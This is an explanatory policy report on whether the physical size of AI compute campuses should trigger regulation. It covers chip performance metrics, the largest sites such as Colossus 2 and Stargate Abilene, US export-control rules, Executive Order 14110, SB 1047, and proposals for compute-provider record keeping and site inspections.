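# Should the Physical Size of AI Compute Campuses Trigger Regulation?

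## What an AI compute campus is and how its size is counted

An AI compute campus is a single site with one or more data center buildings that an operator runs together, mainly for AI training or inference. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until it does well on its training data, and inference means running the finished model for users. The largest campuses draw as much electricity as a city. In September 2024 the largest known site had the computing capacity of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, then the standard AI chip. The record has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements.

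Governments already regulate power plants, water use and construction, and the US government restricts exports of the chips these campuses use. The open question is whether the size of a campus should by itself trigger further legal duties. A rule based on size would need a unit, which could be computing capacity, electricity, cooling or land. Campuses rank differently depending on the unit. The second-largest campus by electricity, for example, is the third-largest by computing capacity.

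### From the chip to the campus

Chips do the processing for AI models, which consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a kind of chip that Nvidia and others first sold for drawing video-game images, does thousands of these calculations at once. Google and Amazon design their own chips for the same work.

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The table in *Power & grid demand*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 10^26.7 FLOP, or roughly a 5 followed by 26 zeros. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast hardware can do this work. An H100 chip has a top speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, the figure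 that Epoch AI uses in *Largest AI Data Center*. Longer numbers are more precise but slower to multiply, so a chip's stated speed is hard to interpret without the bit length.

US export law deals with this through a score that combines the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the formula for total processing performance (TPP) in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

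TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can in theory do each second. The 2 is there because the industry conventionally counts each step as two operations. For an H100, 2 × MacTOPS is 1,979 at a bit length of 8, which gives a TPP of 15,832. BIS set its main threshold at 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest value counts.

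A chip's TPP score is the same whether a company owns one or half a million. To measure a whole site, Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, defined in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* as the peak performance of one H100. Raw chip counts can be very misleading. At Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, the first 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors equal 278,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). At New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs a campus for Anthropic, nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal only about 300,000, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026).

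Operators mount chips in racks, metal cabinets that supply the chips with electricity and connect them to neighboring chips. Rack density is the electrical power supplied to one rack, measured in kilowatts. In its filing for an initial public offering, SpaceX reported about 210 megawatts (MW) of electrical power for computing for the first 110,000 processors at Colossus 2, or 1.9 kilowatts each. A standard Nvidia rack of this generation holds 72 of these processors, so it would need about 137 kilowatts.

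Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, in a cabinet not much larger than a wardrobe. Fans have difficulty removing heat at such densities, so many operators have moved to liquid cooling, which brings liquid to the chips themselves. Crusoe (2025), which built a campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's Stargate project, described a closed loop there that recirculates the same water. The computing hardware in each Abilene building needs about 103 MW, and the cooling system has to remove almost that much heat. Amazon cools New Carlisle with air, however, so a rule that used liquid cooling to identify large AI sites would miss one of the largest.

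Networking joins racks into a cluster, a set of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one job. In a large training run the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, and slow links leave them idle. Crusoe designed each Abilene building to hold up to 50,000 GB200s on a single network. Export law defines a supercomputer similarly. BIS had in mind thousands of processor cores working in parallel in the same location over a high-speed connection, and it excluded machines linked over long distances by the internet.

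The building adds a shell, backup generators and cooling plant. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), a filing for one Abilene building, describes a single-story structure of about 484,960 square feet (11 acres) with an estimated cost of $292 million. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole campus, including chips, works out to $3.9 billion per building, so most of the money goes to the machines.

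A campus adds land and a connection to a large power supply. Abilene has a 1-gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) substation beside an earlier 200 MW one, as well as gas turbines. Colossus 2 has a battery facility and takes power from gas turbines that xAI installed just across the state line in Mississippi. The buildings on a campus need not work as one machine. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data center if they share an owner or operator and stand near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, whether or not a network joins them. Several customers can also share a site, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2.

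### Three ways to state a site's power

News reports tend to give the size of a campus in megawatts, but that number can mean different things. Rated power capacity is the most electricity a site is designed to draw. Crusoe gave a total of 1.2 GW for the eight buildings at Abilene. IT power is the part of that capacity that serves the computing hardware, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts it at 824 MW for the same buildings. The rest goes mostly to cooling and to losses in the electrical equipment.

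Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total power divided by IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. Multiplying 824 MW by 1.4 gives 1,154 MW, close to Crusoe's figure. A law with a threshold of 1,000 MW would therefore cover Abilene if it counted total power, but not if it counted only IT power.

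The third figure is the power a site actually draws. Average consumption is below capacity because chips sit idle between jobs and operators take equipment down for maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that it is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a 1.2 GW campus would average between 720 and 960 MW.

### The largest sites in 2026

In early November 2026, New Carlisle led Epoch AI's ranking by IT power, and Colossus 2 was second at 946 MW. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 had reached 1,246 MW and ranked first. The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates of power and computing capacity. The chip counts and areas come from the sources listed below it.

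| Site | IT power | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Chips | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 550,000 GB200 and GB300 (September) | about 2.6 million sq ft of buildings, together with the older Colossus 1 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | nearly 500,000 Trainium2 in the first 7 of 18 working buildings | 1,200 acres of land |
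| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | up to 400,000 GB200-class, at 50,000 per building | about 4 million sq ft of buildings |

The chip count for Colossus 2 comes from Musk, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). He also promised three more batches of 220,000 chips by the end of December. The site's floor area is the least certain number in the table. It comes from the newsletter measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, and covers three buildings. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives the acreage of New Carlisle and puts the site's eventual power draw at 2.2 GW. Crusoe gave the floor area of Abilene. The published figures mix acres of land with square feet of floor, so they can't be used to rank the three sites by area.

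For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overhead, while New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. Larger campuses are under construction. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to be complete in 2028, would have 2,263 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 MW could easily have 750 or 1,300 MW. The list also leaves out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI calculated that in March 2026 its dataset covered 5.2 million of the roughly 20.2 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, or 26 percent. It looked for the largest sites first and thinks it has missed few of them, so much of the remaining capacity is probably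 in smaller data centers that a high threshold would not reach.

### What export controls cover, and what a size threshold could require

Chip export controls regulate the movement of chips to foreign countries and foreign buyers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that under the US rules of October 2023, whether a chip needs a license depends on its performance, its destination and where the buyer is headquartered. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more requires a license for China and some 40 other countries, as do some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area. If the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, the exporter needs a license for any destination. A sale to a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent, for example, would require one. The rules also contain an end-use control,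 a restriction based on what the buyer will do with an item, for equipment bound for supercomputers in China. BIS has since changed the terms, most recently by opening chips such as Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for sale to China (BIS 2026). None of these provisions puts a duty on an American company that installs American chips at a campus in Indiana or Texas, whatever the campus's size.

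A size threshold is a number describing a site, rather than a chip or a model, above which a legal duty applies. The duty could be light or heavy. Registration would require an operator to give the authorities its name and the site's location and capacity. Reporting would add regular updates on matters such as the chips in use, the power consumed or the identity of large customers. Security standards would require the operator to protect the site against sabotage and against theft of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Inspection would let officials or independent experts enter the site and check what the operator had declared. Under licensing, the operator would need permission before building or switching on, and the authority could refuse it or attach conditions. A cap would limit the capacity of one site, one company or a whole country, and a ban would forbid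 new construction above the threshold. Legislators could combine these duties, requiring registration above a low threshold and a license above a high one. The heavier the duty, the more harm a badly set threshold can do. A needless registration creates some paperwork, while a needless ban could stop a project like Abilene, whose capital cost Epoch AI puts at $31.2 billion.

### Five views

People who would rely on export controls think the main danger is advanced chips reaching hostile governments, and that controlling the chips deals with it without a further rule on the size of domestic sites. A second group would have operators report their large sites and open them to inspection, so that a government knows where the computing capacity is and who uses it before deciding on anything stricter. A third group would freeze or cap capacity because they think AI is advancing faster than anyone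 can make it safe, and large sites are a physical place to stop it. A fourth group would regulate a campus's physical burdens like those of any other heavy user of electricity, water and land, whatever its chips compute. A fifth group would regulate models and their developers instead, because they think the risk comes from what a model can do and how people use it. They could, for example, set a training-compute threshold, which places duties on developers who use more than a certain number of FLOP to train a model.

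## The case for relying on chip export controls

Many countries have the land and electricity for a large AI campus, but few companies can supply the chips. American companies designed the chips in all three of the largest campuses. Supporters of export controls can therefore argue that a separate law about sites is unnecessary, because a government that decides who may buy advanced chips already has large control over who can build a powerful campus. Chips are also easier to regulate than buildings because there are few sellers, those sellers already have to check their foreign customers, and every chip has a TPP score before it leaves the factory. A threshold in megawatts or acres could catch data centers that do ordinary work such as hosting email, while a rule about advanced chips would mostly not affect them.

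The main concern is China's access to America's best AI chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that these chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." He was praising a new export rule and did not discuss domestic sites. But if foreign adversaries are the only danger, a campus in Indiana with American customers needs no special law.

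The case for relying on export controls used to have a weakness, because total processing performance (TPP) is measured per chip, not per campus. But since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued rules that count total computing power, and the newest counts it by facility. If export law can count computing power by facility, a second law with its own threshold and paperwork might add little.

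### From scoring chips to counting quantities

The Biden administration published the first of these rules five days before it left office. The AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a license to export advanced chips to almost any country, but relaxed that requirement depending on the quantity, destination and buyer.

BIS gave countries allocations in total TPP and set up an online dashboard for them. Under an exception for small orders, a single buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. That is about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to the buyer's purchases from all exporters combined, so splitting an order among sellers would not have raised it. The buyer also had to sign a certification before shipment, and exporters could not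 use the exception for sales through distributors. Destinations listed as low-risk, including Australia, Canada and Germany, qualified for easier treatment.

The rule also let data center operators apply to become validated end users, meaning companies that BIS has vetted in advance and that can then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, operators had to meet baseline security obligations, which were to start in January 2026, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). This is good evidence for the view that export law is enough, because BIS had found a way to set security standards for a foreign building by making them a condition of buying chips.

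The evidence goes no further than that because the rule was never put into practice. Exporters generally had to comply from May 15, 2025, but that same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. So nobody found out whether the country allocations would have held, or how buyers would have tried to get around them. The announcement also left unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy advanced chips. About a year later, the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce the license requirement for companies headquartered in China even when they operated elsewhere. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

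In January 2026, BIS put a different kind of quantity limit on sales of H200-class chips to China. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to U.S. customers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The conditions also cover the chips' physical security at the buyer's site and checks to prevent unauthorized remote use.

In March 2026, news outlets reported on a draft rule that counted chips directly, with tiers near 1,000 and 200,000 chips. By August, the expected rule was a "cut-down" version of the Diffusion Rule, and the administration might share it with industry as soon as September, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The rule BIS issued in November sets a threshold in total processing performance (TPP), and the chip tiers are not among its main changes.

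### The November 2026 rule, step by step

For years a Chinese company could rent abroad the chips it could not import. In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An operator in Malaysia could lawfully buy American chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

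BIS released a rule against this on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its stated purpose, in BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and the summary in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license when four conditions hold together:

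1. It exports advanced chips or servers from the United States, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. It knows that the items will go into a data center that provides computing power to certain foreign companies.
3. Those customers, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo.
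4. The computing power provided to them exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

Strictly, the rule is an end-use control on chips, though some news summaries describe it as treating remote access itself as an export. It requires a license when a chip is moved or its use changes, and renting out computing power is the use that BIS wants to review. Wiley therefore concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without completely overturning it.

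Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of the chips involved, and the threshold applies to the amount that restricted customers can use. Suppose a data center in Norway has 100,000 H100s. If it rents 700 of them to a Chinese company, it provides about 11.1 million TPP and stays below the threshold. If it rents 800, it provides about 12.7 million and exceeds it. The other 99,200 chips don't count if their users are Norwegian. The total can also cover several "linked data centers" that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest.

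The third condition applies the headquarters test from the older chip rules to a data center's customers. The embargo list, called Country Group D:5 in the regulations, has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. Sellers and data centers must investigate whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who will use a data center. But a seller that is honestly deceived has not broken this particular provision.

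The duty also continues after delivery. If a data center buys chips for European customers and later starts renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must then get a license, even if it had no part in the original sale. Foreign products with only a small share of American content can normally fall outside US export law, but a server containing a covered American chip stays within this control wherever it was built.

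Data centers that already provided this much computing power to restricted customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions," in BIS's words. That threat is the government's main leverage over operators abroad, because BIS can't switch off chips in Malaysia but can stop their owner from buying the next generation. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may dispute how the rule applies to contracts they signed under the old position.

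BIS reviews each license application on its merits, so an application can succeed. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat. But the same chips can run a recommender or train a language model, so whether the exemption applies depends on what the customer computes, which TPP doesn't measure.

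A separate control now requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt there if BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries that face a license requirement to have foreign contractors make or package advanced chips. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

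Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first asking for comments, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule is "interim final," meaning it already applies while the public comments on it, and comments are due by January 19, 2027. BIS could still change the 12,000,000 figure or the way operators add up their sites, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on both.

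Within days of the rule, Asian data centers began looking for American customers as rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips fell, according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These figures predate the 90-day deadline, and delayed business may come back under a license. Still, they suggest that a quantity limit in export law can change who uses a foreign data center. There was never a chance to test this under the Diffusion Rule.

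### What the rule leaves uncovered

Like the older chip controls, the November rule does not reach a campus in the United States that serves American users. It covers data centers "wherever located," but only when chips are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, and Nvidia does none of these when it delivers chips to Abilene. Colossus 2 has more than 1,900 times the computing capacity at which section 744.24 would apply to service for Chinese customers, but building it creates no obligation to BIS under that section, and neither does building New Carlisle or Abilene.

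The gap extends to American companies' foreign sites. An American company can build a campus of any size in Malaysia without the new country license, provided the reports reach BIS and the company does not rent too much capacity to restricted customers. This rule therefore gives the government regular reports on the company's chips in Malaysia but none on its chips in Texas. That makes sense for export control, because chips in Malaysia are more likely to end up in China, but it makes less sense if the government wants to know where the most computing power is.

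A foreign company serving unrestricted customers can also have a very large site without crossing the new threshold. If a French operator in Norway had only European users, none of its chips would count toward the threshold, however many it installed. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold therefore limits service to certain customers, not the size of data centers. It shows that BIS can count a facility's capacity, which supports the case for export controls, but BIS has no reason to count most of the capacity at most facilities.

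Chinese chips are a harder problem because the rule can fail to achieve its purpose. If a Chinese company designs a chip and a foreign factory makes it with American technology, the US can still intervene under export law, and the November rule tightens the checks on those factories. But if a Chinese factory makes the chip and a Chinese company installs it in China, BIS has no cooperative seller whose license it can refuse. Stricter controls also give Chinese companies more reason to buy such chips. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may respond to the new rule by training at home and running inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A US threshold for domestic sites would not reach those campuses either, so this objection counts against relying on export controls for everything but does not by itself favor an American site rule.

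Buyers have also obtained restricted chips despite the controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is more than the IT power of Colossus 2 if the two figures measure the same thing. According to Stan, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. If the suspicion is right, a license requirement based on headquarters and knowledge works only if the seller has good information about the buyer. The rule's supporters can fairly answer that leaks call for better enforcement, which includes the new license requirement for Singapore.

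The remaining gap comes from the purpose of export law. BIS lists the uses that concern it: weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. A license condition could reduce some of these serious risks, but the rule bases its restrictions on the identity of the foreign customer. It does not test whether an American developer has secured its own model, whether the model behaves as its developer intended, or whether a failure at a domestic site could cause harm. A campus could pass every export check while running an unsafe system, or fail one while doing harmless scientific work for a company whose parent is subject to restrictions.

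Export policy has changed direction often, too. The government published a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, stopped enforcing it in May, relaxed the review of some sales to China in January 2026 and tightened the treatment of remote access in November. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than the usual drafters, had written the last change. An operator planning a campus that will take years to build can't assume that today's threshold will still apply when the campus opens. A site rule could be just as unstable if an agency issued it under similarly broad powers. A number in a statute would last longer, but Congress would have to update it as chips improved.

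### Could other laws fill the gaps?

One reply from supporters of export controls is that the gap in domestic coverage is intentional. American companies are already subject to American courts, contracts and criminal law, and the government can investigate them without first finding out how many chips they own. On this view, a duty triggered only by a site's size would burden legitimate businesses and do nothing about hostile governments. This reply is strong if the main danger is that adversaries will obtain powerful AI. It is weaker if developers might also lose control of a system or release one without testing it properly, because a developer's nationality does little to reduce those risks.

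Supporters of export controls can also accept that some gaps matter and argue for extending existing powers instead of creating a separate system. The House has already passed one such extension, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 to deal with the renting of chips through the cloud, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). BIS already has a unit for computing capacity, a method for adding it up, and experience with security conditions and customer checks. Reusing these would be cheaper than starting over, and companies that sell abroad would have only one set of definitions to learn.

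That answer is convincing for foreign data centers, where the government can make access to future chips conditional on good behavior. It is less convincing for domestic ones, because export law regulates what goes to foreign countries and foreign persons. Congress or the administration would need another legal basis to impose a duty on a company that installs chips at home for its own use. A duty on chip sales would not cover Amazon's New Carlisle campus, because Amazon designed the Trainium2 chips there itself and runs them in its own buildings. To cover that campus, the law would have to apply to installed capacity, which would make it a size threshold even if BIS administered it.

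## The case for reporting and inspecting large AI sites

A law about installed capacity could start with a mild requirement that owners of large sites tell the government where each site is and how much computing power it holds. People can favor this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The US government began collecting related information in 2024 under an executive order, and two bills that year would have added similar requirements to federal and California law. By the end of January 2025, all of these efforts had stopped.

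### Why start with the site

Developers train frontier models, the most advanced models of their time, on tens of thousands of chips at once, which few companies can afford. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) concluded that governments could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. He found the supply chain for AI chips more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use nuclear goods under joint export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He also thought that a leading training run in 2030 could need a 5 GW data center, more than twice the planned size of New Carlisle.

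Sites this large are hard to hide, as Epoch AI's list shows, and officials can count their chips and megawatts. A model is harder to inspect because it is a file on a company's servers, and someone has to test it to learn what it can do.

A site also exists before the models trained there. Belfield points out that until recently, governments learned about a new model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier. Often nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained. A registry of sites wouldn't change that, but it would show which companies could train a new model, possibly months ahead.

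Large sites also run models that the public never sees, and a law that applies only when a company releases a model does not cover them. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), for example, would have required developers to submit test results before they "deployed" a powerful model. The bill defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a model internally for years, perhaps to write software or do research, without that review. The bill's registry would still have included the campus that ran the model.

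This point counts against rules triggered by a model's release, but not against every rule about models. California's SB 1047, for example, would have put duties on developers before training began. A site registry adds a check that doesn't rely on the developer to declare a model. If a company has a very large cluster but reports no training, officials know which company to ask about it.

The case for reporting and inspection depends on computing power staying concentrated. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers could train frontier models across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms let them use far fewer chips. Inference is already easier to spread out, because different users' requests don't have to run on the same cluster. A registry of the largest sites would therefore give a better picture of who can train a frontier model than of where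 people run one.

### Executive Order 14110 and its cluster clause

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023, section 4.2). They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The requirement covered companies, other organizations and individuals, whether or not they trained models themselves.

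The order left the permanent definition of a large cluster to Commerce. In the meantime, machines in a single data center counted if they were connected by fast links and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify a bit length, so the threshold could mean about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits or about 101,000 at 16 bits, where the chip runs at half the speed.

On either reading, the threshold was high for its time, since the largest known site had only about 100,000 H100s almost a year later. But a single building at Abilene, with about 127,000 H100-equivalents, would now exceed it. If computing capacity is measured at 8-bit precision, a data center with Abilene's chips would reach the threshold at about 41 MW of IT power, a twentieth of that campus's total. The order directed Commerce to update the definition as needed, which it would have had to do often to limit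 reporting to the biggest sites.

Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defense. Under the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning "dual-use foundation models," meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies' answers are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how useful they were.

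### The 2024 Commerce proposal

BIS then proposed a permanent system, which it published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. It kept the figure of 10^20 operations per second for clusters and added a trigger for any training run above 10^26 operations. The duty fell on American companies, including their foreign branches, and on anyone else in the United States. It would have worked as follows:

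1. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it had a training run or was acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to within six months. For a cluster due in September, it would have had to give notice by April 15.
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any further questions that BIS asked for clarification.
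4. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time, which is very little for companies that spend billions of dollars on a single campus.

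The size of a cluster would have triggered the questions, but the four topics that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to ask about all concerned models: the company's training plans and how it protected them, who held the model weights and how securely, the results of safety tests, and anything else relevant to the models' safety or to national security. BIS could also have chosen to ask about a site's customers or its use for inference. It explained that it wanted to ensure that the technology was reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was difficult for adversaries to misuse.

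The proposal had opponents. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Some Republicans in Congress thought that the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting this information, according to ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*. (ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group.)

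Biden left office without a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day, January 20, 2025, the law firm Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). He also froze unfinished regulations, which paused the proposal pending a review. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* described the rulemaking under the order as halted from that day. Congress had never enacted the reporting duty, so a new president could end it on his own. Supporters therefore have a good reason to prefer a statute next time, though the revocation is little evidence of whether the reports were worth having.

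### Two bills with site duties

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, S. 5616, on December 19, 2024. The bill defined a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the figure from Biden's executive order. Owners would have had to report their names and the locations of their facilities to a new office in the Commerce Department. They would not have had to report a site's computing power or customers, which makes the bill's registry weaker than the one in the executive order. But anyone who broke the bill's rules would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day.

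The bill was much stricter about models than about sites, which it sought only to list. The new office could have taken up to 90 days to review a powerful model before its release and prohibited the release if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Someone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

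The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* put a different kind of duty on sites, which applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator of the computing cluster had to find out who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing power for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years, give them to California's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The penalty for a first violation was up to $50,000, and penalties for related violations could total up to $10 million.

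Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He mentioned that the bill covered companies that supply computing power, but he made no separate objection to their duties. The veto also blocked the bill's cluster provisions. His criticism of thresholds applies to them too, because they would have taken effect only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

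### What compute providers can see

The cluster duties in SB 1047 resemble a wider proposal to use compute providers, the companies that supply computing power to AI developers, as intermediaries between developers and the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these providers to banks, which have to check their customers' identities and watch for money laundering. The paper proposes that providers secure their sites, keep records of who uses how much computing power, verify what customers tell regulators, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules.

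Providers would mostly keep records of information they already collect for billing. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 percent of their top 8-bit speed. Multiplying the number of chips by this reduced speed and by the 2.6 million seconds in 30 days gives about 10^26 operations, the level at which Executive Order 14110 required a developer to report a model. The provider knows the number of chips and the rental period from its bill, and it can measure how busy the chips were without reading the customer's code or data.

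As verifiers, providers would compare this with what the customer declares. Heim and colleagues think basic technical data about how the hardware runs would probably also let a provider distinguish large-scale training from inference. A training run keeps the same group of chips busy for weeks and sends a lot of traffic between them, whereas inference rises and falls with users' requests. A customer that told the government it was only running a chatbot would struggle to explain a month of steady computation with heavy traffic between chips.

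A provider can't tell from this information what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing," in which hardware protects data while processing it, might eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing their secrets. They also list unsolved problems, including customers who disguise one kind of work as another and AI companies that move to countries with weaker oversight.

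Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model. According to ARI, Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024 but never finished it. Heim and colleagues would also require record keeping for domestic customers who use enough computing power to train frontier models. The size of the customer's job would trigger this requirement, and the size of the site would matter only because a small site can't host such a job.

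The analogy with banks works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies, as Amazon and Anthropic are at New Carlisle. Even then, the provider has a reason to keep a large customer happy. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI trains its own models and also rents capacity to others, so it would be checking itself for part of the site. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover such internal use, so that a developer can't escape them by claiming that it isn't a customer. Even with that rule, somebody from outside would have to check the records.

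### From reports to inspections

Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive detailed, anonymized reports on chip use. The auditors could also send cryptographic challenges, small calculations with a deadline, to chips chosen at random. A chip that misses the deadline may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Later, inspectors could visit to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the usage reports matched what they found.

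Inspections could also help enforce export controls, a use Belfield mentions. If a company buys 100,000 chips and an inspector finds only 90,000 at its site, the rest may have gone to someone who isn't allowed to have them. People whose main concern is China therefore have a reason to support some domestic inspections.

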